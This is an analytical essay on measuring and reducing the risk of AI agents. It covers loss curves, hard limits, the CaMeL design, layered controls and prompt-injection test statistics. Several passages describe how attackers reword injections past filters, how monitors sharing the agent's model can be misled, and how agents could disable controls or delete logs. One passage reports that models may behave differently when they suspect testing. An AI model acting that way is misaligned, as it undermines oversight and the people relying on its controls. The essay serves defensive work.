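They treat a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the most damaging. This gives, for each size of loss, the probability of losing at least that much:

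G(x) = P(L ≥ x)

Kaplan and Garrick call this a risk curve. In security it is usually called a loss exceedance curve. The retailer's table of four losses and their yearly chances gave four points on such a curve. NIST's December 2025 guidance on cybersecurity and enterprise risk includes an example in which an imaginary organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives probability times consequence as an often-used definition of risk before turning to Kaplan and Garrick's more general one. Kaplan and Garrick considered the simpler definition misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a 1% annual chance of losing $10 million and a certain annual loss of $100,000 both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year, but only the $10 million loss could close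 a small company.

Kaplan and Garrick's curve ends on the right at what they label the "maximum possible damage". The argument is that a fallible control lowers the curve, sometimes a long way, but doesn't move its right-hand end.

They also distinguish risk from hazard, which they define as the same list of scenarios and damages without the probabilities. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They write that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. In these terms, a fallible control changes the probabilities and may add milder scenarios to the list, but it doesn't remove any.

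Analysts who have no full list of scenarios can simulate the curve. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes the usual method. The analyst estimates how often incidents happen and fits a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to published losses for the industry. A computer then generates thousands of simulated years and counts how many have losses above each amount. According to the paper, the log-normal understates the most extreme losses, so the simulated curve is least reliable near the worst case. The log-normal also has no upper limit, so unless the analyst caps each loss at what the agent can reach, the curve has no endpoint and can't be used to tell whether a control changed the worst case.

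### A million records

An invented example shows how much the parts of the curve can change independently. An agent can access 1,000,000 customer records. Each year, an attacker has a 10% chance of hijacking the agent, and a successful attacker takes all the records. The expected loss is 100,000 records a year.

The company adds a filter that cuts the chance of a successful hijack to 1% a year. It then divides the records into segments of 10,000 and gives the agent access to one segment at a time. In 5% of hijacks, the segmentation fails completely and the attacker gets every record.

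| Set-up | Chance of any loss in a year | Chance of losing over 10,000 records | Largest loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10% | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Filter | 1% | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Filter and segmentation | 1% | 0.05% | 1,000,000 | 595 |

The last figure is the sum of two cases. When the segmentation holds, the contribution is 0.01 × 0.95 × 10,000 = 95 records. When it fails, the contribution is 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 500 records. (The multiplication assumes that whatever defeats the filter doesn't also make the segmentation more likely to fail.)

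Over 10,000 such years, we would expect about 100 hijacks. In 95 of them the company loses 10,000 records, and in the other five it loses all one million. Those five hijacks account for 84% of all the records lost.

The controls make the expected loss 168 times smaller and cut the chance of a total loss from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2,000 a year, but the largest loss is the same in every row.

The split between 95 and 500 also affects what the company should do next. Making the segments ten times smaller would cut the 95 to 9.5 and leave the 500 unchanged, so the expected loss would fall from 595 to about 510. Halving the rate at which the segmentation fails would reduce the expected loss to about 348. If the two projects cost the same, halving the failure rate is the better investment, even though smaller segments would look better in a demonstration because nearly every simulated hijack would end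 with fewer stolen records.

Real cyber losses are similarly concentrated. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that the largest 0.5% added up to about as much as the other 99.5%. The average loss was higher than nine out of ten individual losses. These figures cover many companies and kinds of event, so they don't show that fallible controls cause the concentration. But they suggest the invented example isn't unusual in having an average that depends mostly on its rarest case.

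### Is the claim trivial?

A critic could say that the argument proves nothing. If "a real chance" means any probability above zero, then no control has ever lowered a worst case, and the argument can't help us choose between controls.

The critic is right about that reading. The alternative is to measure the worst case at a probability threshold, as with the retailer's two databases. The claim then has some content, but it's no longer always true:

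| Threshold per year | No controls | Filter | Filter and segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With a probability cutoff of 1 in 1,000, the two controls together reduce the worst case by a factor of 100, because the total loss now has a 1 in 2,000 chance and is excluded. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, they don't change the worst case. With a cutoff of 1 in 20, the filter alone reduces it to zero, which is an absurd result for an agent that can leak a million records.

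Whether the claim is true depends on the definition of "worst case." If the worst case includes only losses with a probability of at least p, a fallible control lowers it by reducing the probability of the largest loss from at least p to below p. Two teams can agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether the controls changed the worst case. A team that picks its threshold after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer it wants.

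The worst case at 1 in 1,000 is also sensitive to the estimate that segmentation fails in 5% of hijacks. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of a total loss is exactly 1 in 1,000, and the worst case is a million records again. Kaplan and Garrick handle this uncertainty by drawing a family of curves instead of one, so that a reader can see, for example, how high the curve might be with 90% confidence.

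The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to each agent or to the whole company. If a company has 50 such agents, each with its own million records and failing independently, there is about a 2.5% chance each year that at least one of them will lose all its records. The company therefore exceeds a threshold of 1 in 1,000 even though each agent meets it.

Kaplan and Garrick answered a version of the critic's complaint. Opponents of a well-known reactor safety study had argued that they could never trust its result because any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a line called "other" for everything nobody had thought of, and giving it a probability like the rest. There is always some evidence about that probability, because we know that nothing of the sort has happened yet. The objection that anything is possible then becomes a question about how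 likely the unlisted scenarios are.

A million records can be lost if an attacker gets an email past the filter while the segmentation is broken. The company can estimate the probability of each step, so this path doesn't belong in "other". The argument is useful for agents because it identifies a specific path to the largest loss, and that path may be too probable to ignore when the loss is large enough.

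### A model that holds severity fixed

FRIESA-K, a model from July 2026, has the argument's conclusion built into its formula. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, designed it to score one failure path at a time. In one of their two examples, a corrupted loan document enters a bank's agent, distorts its decisions, slips past a delayed review and affects the bank's dealings with outsiders. The score for a path is

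R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) ÷ K

F is how often the threat arises, Rᵢ how exposed the path is, and E how easy it is to exploit. S is the severity of the path's final consequence, and A is how much the damage spreads along the way. Only K depends on the controls. It is the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them.

Karim and colleagues find those probabilities by modeling the system as moving at random between conditions such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and recovered. Catastrophe is a condition that the system never leaves. Better controls change how quickly the system moves between conditions, for instance by making containment faster. The model gives the chance that the system has reached catastrophe by a chosen time.

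The other example is a warehouse robot that must stop before it hits something, over a window of 0.75 seconds. With controls, the chance of catastrophe is 50.6%, and K is 1.527, so without controls the chance would be about 77%. The severity, S, is 1.8 million in both cases because its formula has no term for controls.

For the million records, K would be 10% ÷ 0.05% = 200. The filter contributes a factor of 10 and the segmentation a factor of 20. Karim and colleagues allow this kind of multiplication as an approximation when the controls act separately. With the other factors held constant, the score falls by a factor of 200, but the expected loss fell only by a factor of 168. The difference comes from the 95 records a year that the company can expect to lose when the segmentation works. This path treats a contained hijack as a catastrophe avoided and leaves out its smaller loss. To include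 that loss, the analyst would have to add a second path that ends with the loss of 10,000 records.

FRIESA-K's designers assumed that controls leave severity unchanged, so FRIESA-K is not evidence for that claim. The assumption is useful because it prevents anyone from counting the same control twice, once as making harm less likely and again as making it smaller.

The robot's residual score is about 2.56 million, which is higher than its severity of 1.8 million, so it isn't an expected loss in the same units. Karim and colleagues state that they did not calibrate the scores to money or physical harm, and that readers should only compare them with one another. Experts chose the parameter values, and the paper lists replacing them with measurements as future work. The model also treats the factors in the numerator as independent, though a path that is easier to exploit will probably attract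 more attempts.

Other models make different assumptions about what controls do. In *Cyber Risk Assessment for Capital Management* (2022), which helps companies decide how much capital to hold against cyber losses, additional controls reduce the impact of incidents but not their likelihood. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the more common view that preventive controls make failures less frequent and recovery controls limit their impact. NIST's guidance also counts both as ways to mitigate a risk.

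Expected loss can't be used to decide which assumption is better. Suppose one analyst attributes the whole effect of the company's two controls to lower impact, and estimates a 10% chance of losing 5,950 records. Another attributes it all to lower likelihood, and estimates a 0.0595% chance of losing 1,000,000. Both calculate an expected loss of 595 records a year, but the second analyst's worst case is 168 times the first's. Both analysts are wrong about the example, because the filter reduced the likelihood of a hijack and the segmentation reduced the impact of most hijacks.

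## Controls that do lower the worst case

The filter and the segmentation made the company less likely to lose its million records, but the database still held all of them. A chemical engineer would probably ask why the agent needed a million records. Safety engineers have long distinguished between reducing a hazard and guarding against it, and the distinction applies fairly well to agents.

### What you don't have can't leak

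In 1974, a leak at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapour-cloud explosions on record. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Little of it reacted on each pass, so the plant kept a large amount circulating, hot and under pressure.

Trevor Kletz, an engineer at the British company ICI, suggested in a late-1970s lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" that companies should eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures (American Institute of Chemical Engineers [AIChE], 2012). Engineers now call this inherently safer design. The idea is much older than the chemical industry. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of building a riverside village on high ground instead of holding back floods with dikes.

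A later paper, Kletz's *Inherently Safer Plants*, lists several ways to do this. A plant can use less of a hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less hazardous form, or do without the hazardous equipment or step. Kletz thinks the best way to prevent a leak is to use "so little that it hardly matters if it all leaks out".

The 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, shows how much storing less of a hazardous chemical can reduce the worst case. The plant made the gas that leaked, methyl isocyanate, for use in a later production step. Storing it was convenient but not essential. According to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, if the plant had used the chemical as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

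Kletz also warns against confusing inherent safety with passive safety, using fire protection as an example. A water spray is active, because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive because it works without being turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that doesn't burn.

### How safety engineers rank controls

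*Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, ranks measures for protecting workers in this order: elimination, substitution, engineering controls such as ventilation, administrative controls such as training, and protective equipment. The top three are more effective because they depend less on what people do. Having a clerk approve an assistant's replies is an administrative control. CDC adds that users can't modify the best engineering controls. For an agent, that would mean it can't change its own permissions.

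The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), or MIL-STD-882E, has a similar order of preference for military systems. Its lowest probability level, "Eliminated", is only for accidents that can no longer happen, and training, warnings or protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level. Under the standard, design changes and added safety devices can reduce a hazard's severity without eliminating it.

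Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method common in car manufacturing, traditionally has a stricter rule. Engineers list the ways a part could fail, then score each failure for its severity, its likely frequency, and how likely checks are to catch it. Under the rule, only a design change can lower the severity score. More inspections may catch more faulty brakes before they leave the factory, but they don't make a brake failure on a motorway less dangerous. The usual claim about agents is similar, but it doesn't include the exception for design changes.

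Some measures reduce severity without removing the hazard. The trade magazine SHP Online gives the example of safety nets, which reduce the consequences of a fall but don't make it less likely. According to the training firm Quality Training Portal, a system that monitors itself can also reduce the severity of a fault's effect by responding to the fault, and a newer kind of automotive failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for such systems takes this into account.

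That lower severity applies only when the response works. Abbas and Joyce (2017) argue in *Methods for Analyzing Severity Mitigation in FMEA* that an analysis should also cover the case where the failure occurs and the response does not, and the case where the response occurs without a failure. Like a net, the segmentation of the million records reduces the loss only when it holds. Builders could lower the worst case of a fall by assembling the roof on the ground, where nobody can fall twenty metres.

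### A test for hard limits

A hard limit on an agent is a bound that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. A measure qualifies if its bound still holds when the agent ignores its instructions and uses every tool and password it has, as often and as fast as possible, in whatever order causes the most harm.

In symbols, let S be the set of all sequences of actions the agent could carry out. The worst case is

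W = max loss(s), over all s in S

A hard limit either removes harmful sequences from S or caps the loss from all of them, whereas a filter leaves those sequences in S and only makes the agent less likely to choose one.

An instruction in the prompt fails this test. An alert fails too, because the agent may finish before anyone responds. An approval step is a less clear case. The clerk is outside the agent, but the agent writes the draft the clerk reads and could word it so that the clerk approves something harmful.

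These measures can pass the test, though each bounds only one kind of loss:

| Measure | What it bounds |
|---|---|
| Data the agent never holds | How much the agent can disclose by any route |
| A missing tool | Effects that only this tool could produce |
| A database login without write permission | Changes and deletions made through this login |
| A spending limit that the bank enforces | Money leaving the account in a given period |
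| Backups the agent's credentials cannot reach | Permanent loss of data, except for changes since the last good copy |
| Privileges lowered to those of the text's author | Harm from an injection, to what its author could already do |

Deleting data the agent doesn't need lowers the largest possible loss. Suppose the company with the million records deletes all but the 100,000 that the agent's task needs. The filter and the segmentation work as before, so the hijacks that the segmentation contains still add 95 records a year to the expected loss. When the segmentation fails, the attacker now gets at most 100,000 records, which adds 0.01 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 50 records a year. The expected loss falls from 595 to 145 records a year, and the largest possible loss falls from 1,000,000 to 100,000 records.

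The chance of losing everything the agent can reach is still 1 in 2,000 a year, so the improvement comes entirely from reducing the impact. To reduce the expected loss to 145 through better segmentation alone, the company would have to cut the failure rate from 5% to about 0.45%. Even then, an attacker could take a million records.

The company has to delete every copy the agent could reach, including any in logs and test databases. If it moves the 900,000 records to an archive instead, the new maximum holds only while the agent cannot open the archive.

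Removing an agent's email tool prevents it from sending mail only if no other tool can do so. An agent with a shell, which runs arbitrary commands, can often write its own program to send mail. The assessor should therefore check what the agent can still do, not just which tools are listed.

**A login without write permission** does not prevent disclosure, as the manager's read-only assistant showed. It may also leave some writes possible. Some databases let users run stored procedures, small programs kept in the database, with the privileges of whoever wrote them. A login that cannot write to a table directly may still be able to change it by running one of these programs.

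**A daily spending limit at the bank** puts a hard limit on the rate of loss, but the total also depends on when someone notices. If the bank blocks payments above a total of $2,000 a day, an agent can still lose $60,000 in the 30 days before anyone reads the statement. A separate account holding only $2,000 would limit the total, as long as it has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically. Limiting the retailer's database to 20 records an hour has the same problem. If nobody notices for a year, 175,200 records can leak, which is most of the database.

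Backups lower the worst case if the agent can't reach them and the company keeps some copies for longer than it might take to discover the damage. Retention matters because an agent can corrupt data before it is backed up. Suppose an agent changes a few customer addresses every day, and the company keeps each backup for 30 days. If nobody notices for 40 days, every remaining backup contains some wrong addresses.

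**Privileges that follow the text.** When the retailer's assistant opens an outsider's email, software outside the model could reduce its access to what that outsider already has, such as the ability to ask about their own orders. An injection would then gain the outsider nothing. If the model reads text from several people, it should have only the permissions they all share:

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

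where Pᵢ is the set of things that author i may do. The restriction has to last as long as the text, or anything the model wrote after reading it, stays in the model's input. The software also has to know who really wrote the text, because anyone who can forge a manager's email would get the manager's privileges. And the limit does little about ordinary mistakes, which the agent can still make while working with full privileges on a manager's own request.

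### CaMeL

Restricting the whole agent like this is crude, because a single email from an outsider can stop it from doing anything else. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design as two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan.

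Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to answer a customer who wants to know when a parcel will arrive. The *privileged* model receives only the clerk's request. It writes a plan, in a restricted form of Python, to fetch the customer's message, extract the order number, look up the delivery date and send a reply. The interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls. To extract the order number, it passes the message to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value.

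If the message contains an injection, the quarantined model may follow it and return the wrong order number, but it cannot instruct the privileged model or add a step to the plan. Simon Willison proposed this two-model design in 2023.

A wrong value can still do harm, for example if the plan takes the reply address from the message. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source, and the interpreter checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. The policy might forbid sending order details to an address taken from an incoming message.

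To apply the test to CaMeL, suppose the quarantined model returns the most harmful value it can. The worst case is then the most harm the plan can do with that value while staying within the policy. CaMeL can guarantee a low worst case only if someone has written a policy that rules out the harmful uses.

CaMeL blocks most attacks in evaluations, but results differ on how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, while performing comparably on the tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which studies how information flows through agents, reran CaMeL with policy checks on and found that it blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, some injections got through.

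Two of those injections succeeded on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The agent wrote a plan with a loop that could call whichever tool the file specified, so whoever wrote the file could control the agent. Policy checks don't solve a related problem. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill using the details in a document, the agent has to trust the document, and a label showing where the account number came from can't establish whether the bill is genuine. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems struggled with the same few cases, including such a payment, and suggests that this is a limit of the whole approach.

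Some of the disagreement about usefulness may come from how the evaluators described the tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, reports that reasonable performance required adding a full description of what each tool returns. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle the output before seeing it. The paper describes writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job.

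CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that use only prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026). However, *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for another system, RANDORI. If other researchers can reproduce that result, the collapse in usefulness is specific to CaMeL rather than inherent in enforcing limits outside the model.

### The cost in usefulness

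Inherently safer design can save a chemical company money, because smaller quantities need smaller equipment, but companies have been slow to adopt it. Kletz describes a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Operating managers doubted its reliability, and project engineers did not want to risk delays for a saving that was small relative to the whole project.

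Limits on agents often meet more resistance, because the access that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful. Suppose the retailer's assistant answers 1,000 messages a day, and 40 of them involve a second customer's account, such as a spouse's. With the one-customer login, the assistant has to pass these to a clerk, which costs $4 each, or about $58,000 a year.

With only the filter and the alert, the average yearly loss is $120,000. Adding the login reduces it to 6% × $50, or $3. The login is therefore worth its cost on average, even before the retailer considers how much worse one $10 million loss would be than many small ones. If 100 messages a day needed a clerk, the login would cost $146,000 a year, more than the average loss it prevents, but the retailer might still pay that much to avoid a loss it could not survive.

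How difficult and expensive a limit is also depends on when a company adds it. CDC notes that elimination and substitution can be the simplest and cheapest options while a process is still being designed, but are among the hardest to add to an existing one. A developer who gives a new agent a narrow login has little to undo. If the agent starts with broader access, other teams may rely on that access six months later, which makes it harder to remove.

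### Hard limits are software too

One objection is that a database's permission system is also software, so it may have an unknown flaw, and an administrator can set it up wrongly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL on similar grounds, because its plans use a form of Python that is hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information goes. If any probability above zero counts as a real chance, neither a permission nor a filter can lower the worst case.

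This objection is correct for permissions, bank limits and CaMeL's interpreter. They resemble Kletz's fire insulation, which works without anyone activating it but can fall off. The objection does not apply to records once every copy has been deleted, because no software flaw can leak them. But Kletz cautions that inherently safer designs do not guarantee complete safety, and deleting customer records does not stop an agent from making a bad payment.

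There is still an important difference between a permission and a filter. A filter's decision depends on text that the attacker writes, so the attacker can keep rewording an injection until one version gets through. Suppose each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success. After 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

A correctly configured database rejects a forbidden query all 10,000 times, because it checks the login and the table, not the wording of the email. The attacker needs a flaw in the database or a mistake in its configuration to get past it.

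Permissions are also easier to check than injection filters. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to read another customer's record. If the database returns it, the engineer has found a specific mistake and can fix it. When a filter misses an injection, the engineer can block that wording, but an attacker can try countless others.

The difference gets smaller as agents get better at finding flaws in software. The worst an agent can do then includes breaking the permission system, so the test becomes harder to pass. A company with a very capable agent should therefore rely more on deleting data and removing tools, and less on permissions that the agent might bypass.

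## Layered controls and how small a probability can be shown to be

A filter can miss an attack and a permission can contain a mistake, so security teams rarely rely on just one control. In defence in depth, a team puts several controls between an attacker and the harm, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Suppose the retailer's mail filter misses 1 injection in 100, and a second filter, which checks outgoing mail for customer data, also misses 1 in 100. It is tempting to multiply:

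1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

A third layer of the same quality would bring this probability to one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning an attack that gets past the first layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

### Shared failures

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several controls at once. Suppose a tenth of each filter's failures come from a weakness that both filters share. The shared weakness lets an attack past both filters 0.1% of the time. The other failures, 0.9% for each filter, are independent. The chance that both filters fail is then about

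0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

or 1 in 925. Adding more layers with the same shared weakness hardly helps:

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

Adding layers cannot bring the figure in the last column below 1 in 1,000. If the retailer keeps two filters and halves the share of failures they have in common, the figure falls to about 1 in 1,700.

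Layers can also fail together without any single flaw connecting them, because some attacks are harder for every filter. Suppose 1 injection in 100 uses an unfamiliar technique that each filter misses half the time, and each filter misses 0.5% of the rest. Each filter still misses about 1% overall. Even if the two filters fail independently on any given attack, the chance that both miss is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.0025

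or 1 in 400. In general, let θ be the chance that a particular attack gets past one filter, and suppose the second filter has the same weaknesses. Across all attacks, the chance of getting past both is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the simple multiplication, and the second is the variance, which measures how much attacks differ in difficulty. The variance is never negative, so any error from using the multiplication alone here understates the risk. These figures are for an attacker who picks techniques at random. An attacker who knows about the unfamiliar technique will use only that, and will get past both filters one time in four.

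Software engineers have had this problem for decades. In design diversity, separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they won't contain the same bugs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that this improves reliability over a single version, but no agreement on how much.

Controls on agents are especially likely to share causes of failure. The monitor is often a language model too, sometimes the same one as the agent, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the monitor. The agent's credentials may let it change the filter's settings or delete the logs that the alert depends on. If the agent and its controls run on the same host, anyone who takes over that machine can switch off all the controls. Attackers, unlike natural hazards such as floods, also adapt and will look for weaknesses that the controls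 share.

### Repeated attempts

Because an attacker can keep rewording an injection, a success rate per attempt says little by itself. At 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The 1% figure is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports it as the success rate of an adaptive attacker in Anthropic's tests, and describes it as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem. An attacker can also try repeatedly, since anyone can send the retailer 300 emails.

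Measured success rates do climb with repetition, but more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older model on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that attacks succeed almost at once on some tasks and nearly always fail on others, so a hundredth attempt on a resistant task has a much lower chance of success than 4.7%. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker who can choose among many companies will look for the easy targets, and one who learns from each failure may do better than a fixed list of attacks.

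Repeated attempts also make two filters weaker than a filter and a permission, even if a single attack is equally likely to get past either pair. Two independent filters that each miss 1% of attacks let through 1 in 10,000, so after 30,000 attempts the attacker has a 95% chance of success. Suppose a database permission with a 1% chance of containing an exploitable mistake replaces the second filter. If the existence of the mistake is independent of which attacks get past the filter, a given attack still has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. But the attacker can succeed only if the mistake exists, so the total chance of success never exceeds 1%, however many attempts there are. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design for safety systems that makes the probability of failure similarly easy to calculate.

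### Published success rates

AI developers report prompt-injection tests in system cards, the documents about a model's abilities and safety that they publish with it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 on an indirect-injection benchmark. Indirect injection includes attacks like the line hidden in the outsider's email. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

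OpenAI published figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, on October 7, 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model was 99.99% robust to direct injections and 97.13% robust to indirect ones. If the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections is for single attempts, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. If each test allowed many attempts, the result is much better.

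Gray Swan has since launched a tracker that tests models independently of their developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

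The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the chance of at least one success was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Adding safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A company that uses the model to operate a browser would therefore learn almost nothing from the coding result.

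A threat model needs a yearly likelihood, and to get one from these figures, the retailer has to estimate how many attackers will try and how persistent they will be. If ten attackers a year each make 15 attempts, and each attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in those 15, the chance that at least one attacker succeeds is about 18%. The figures also don't show how large the loss would be, since a benchmark can count a leaked address and a leaked database as one success each.

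### What a test without failures can show

For Opus 5 in a browser, the success rate was zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero successes in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

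p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%. With 3,000 trials and no successes, it is about 0.1%. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 clean trials, and to support 1 in a million, about three million.

A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then sees n trials without a failure. The chance that the next n trials also pass without a failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. So after 3,000 clean trials, there is still about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000.

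Running a software agent 30,000 times is much easier than finding 30,000 attacks that really differ. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH attacked a small model with two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods that neither had seen. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

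The researchers think that the tools kept rewording a few tricks that worked. Forty tasks is a small sample, and they picked tasks that were already known weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. If a team's 3,000 trials consist of 30 techniques in 100 wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the team has in effect run 30 trials, and the bound is close to 10% rather than 0.1%.

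A bound from testing covers only attacks similar to those in the test. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent with an attack success rate of 0.00% in 72 scenarios run ten times each, before a researcher's targeted attack succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small sample. Testers can widen the range of attacks by inviting outsiders to write them, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in a large public competition on indirect prompt injection.

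Tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Some models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's two newest models expressed this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

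The general problem is much older than language models. In their follow-up paper *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that they wrote the original in response to a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, supporting that claim would take about three billion hours of failure-free operation, or roughly 340,000 years for a single system. The original, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), considered whether other evidence could fill the gap, including the trend in failures as engineers fix bugs, models of the system's structure, and good engineering practice. Combining these sources supports a stronger claim than testing alone, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that it still falls far short of such requirements.

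An agent's controls don't have to meet aircraft safety standards, but a team that multiplies the failure probabilities of three layers and reports "one in a million" is making the same kind of claim. Nobody has observed that failure rate, so the evidence for it is only as good as the assumption that the layers fail independently.

### When the assessment itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, study what a very small calculated probability is worth. An analyst who reports a one-in-a-billion risk has really estimated the risk *if the analysis is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

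P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term alone is then one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

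Ord and colleagues argue that 1 in 1,000 is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish failures in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Even calculation errors are more common than they might seem. Hospital staff, for example, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a life may depend on it.

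For layered controls, the weakest part is usually the model, because that is where the analyst assumes independence. Suppose a team calculates that three layers will all fail one time in a million. There is a 1% chance that the team has overlooked a weakness common to all three, in which case they fail together 1 time in 100. The probability is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. A fourth layer would make the first term even smaller and leave the total almost unchanged. The team would do better to spend its time looking for the overlooked weakness.

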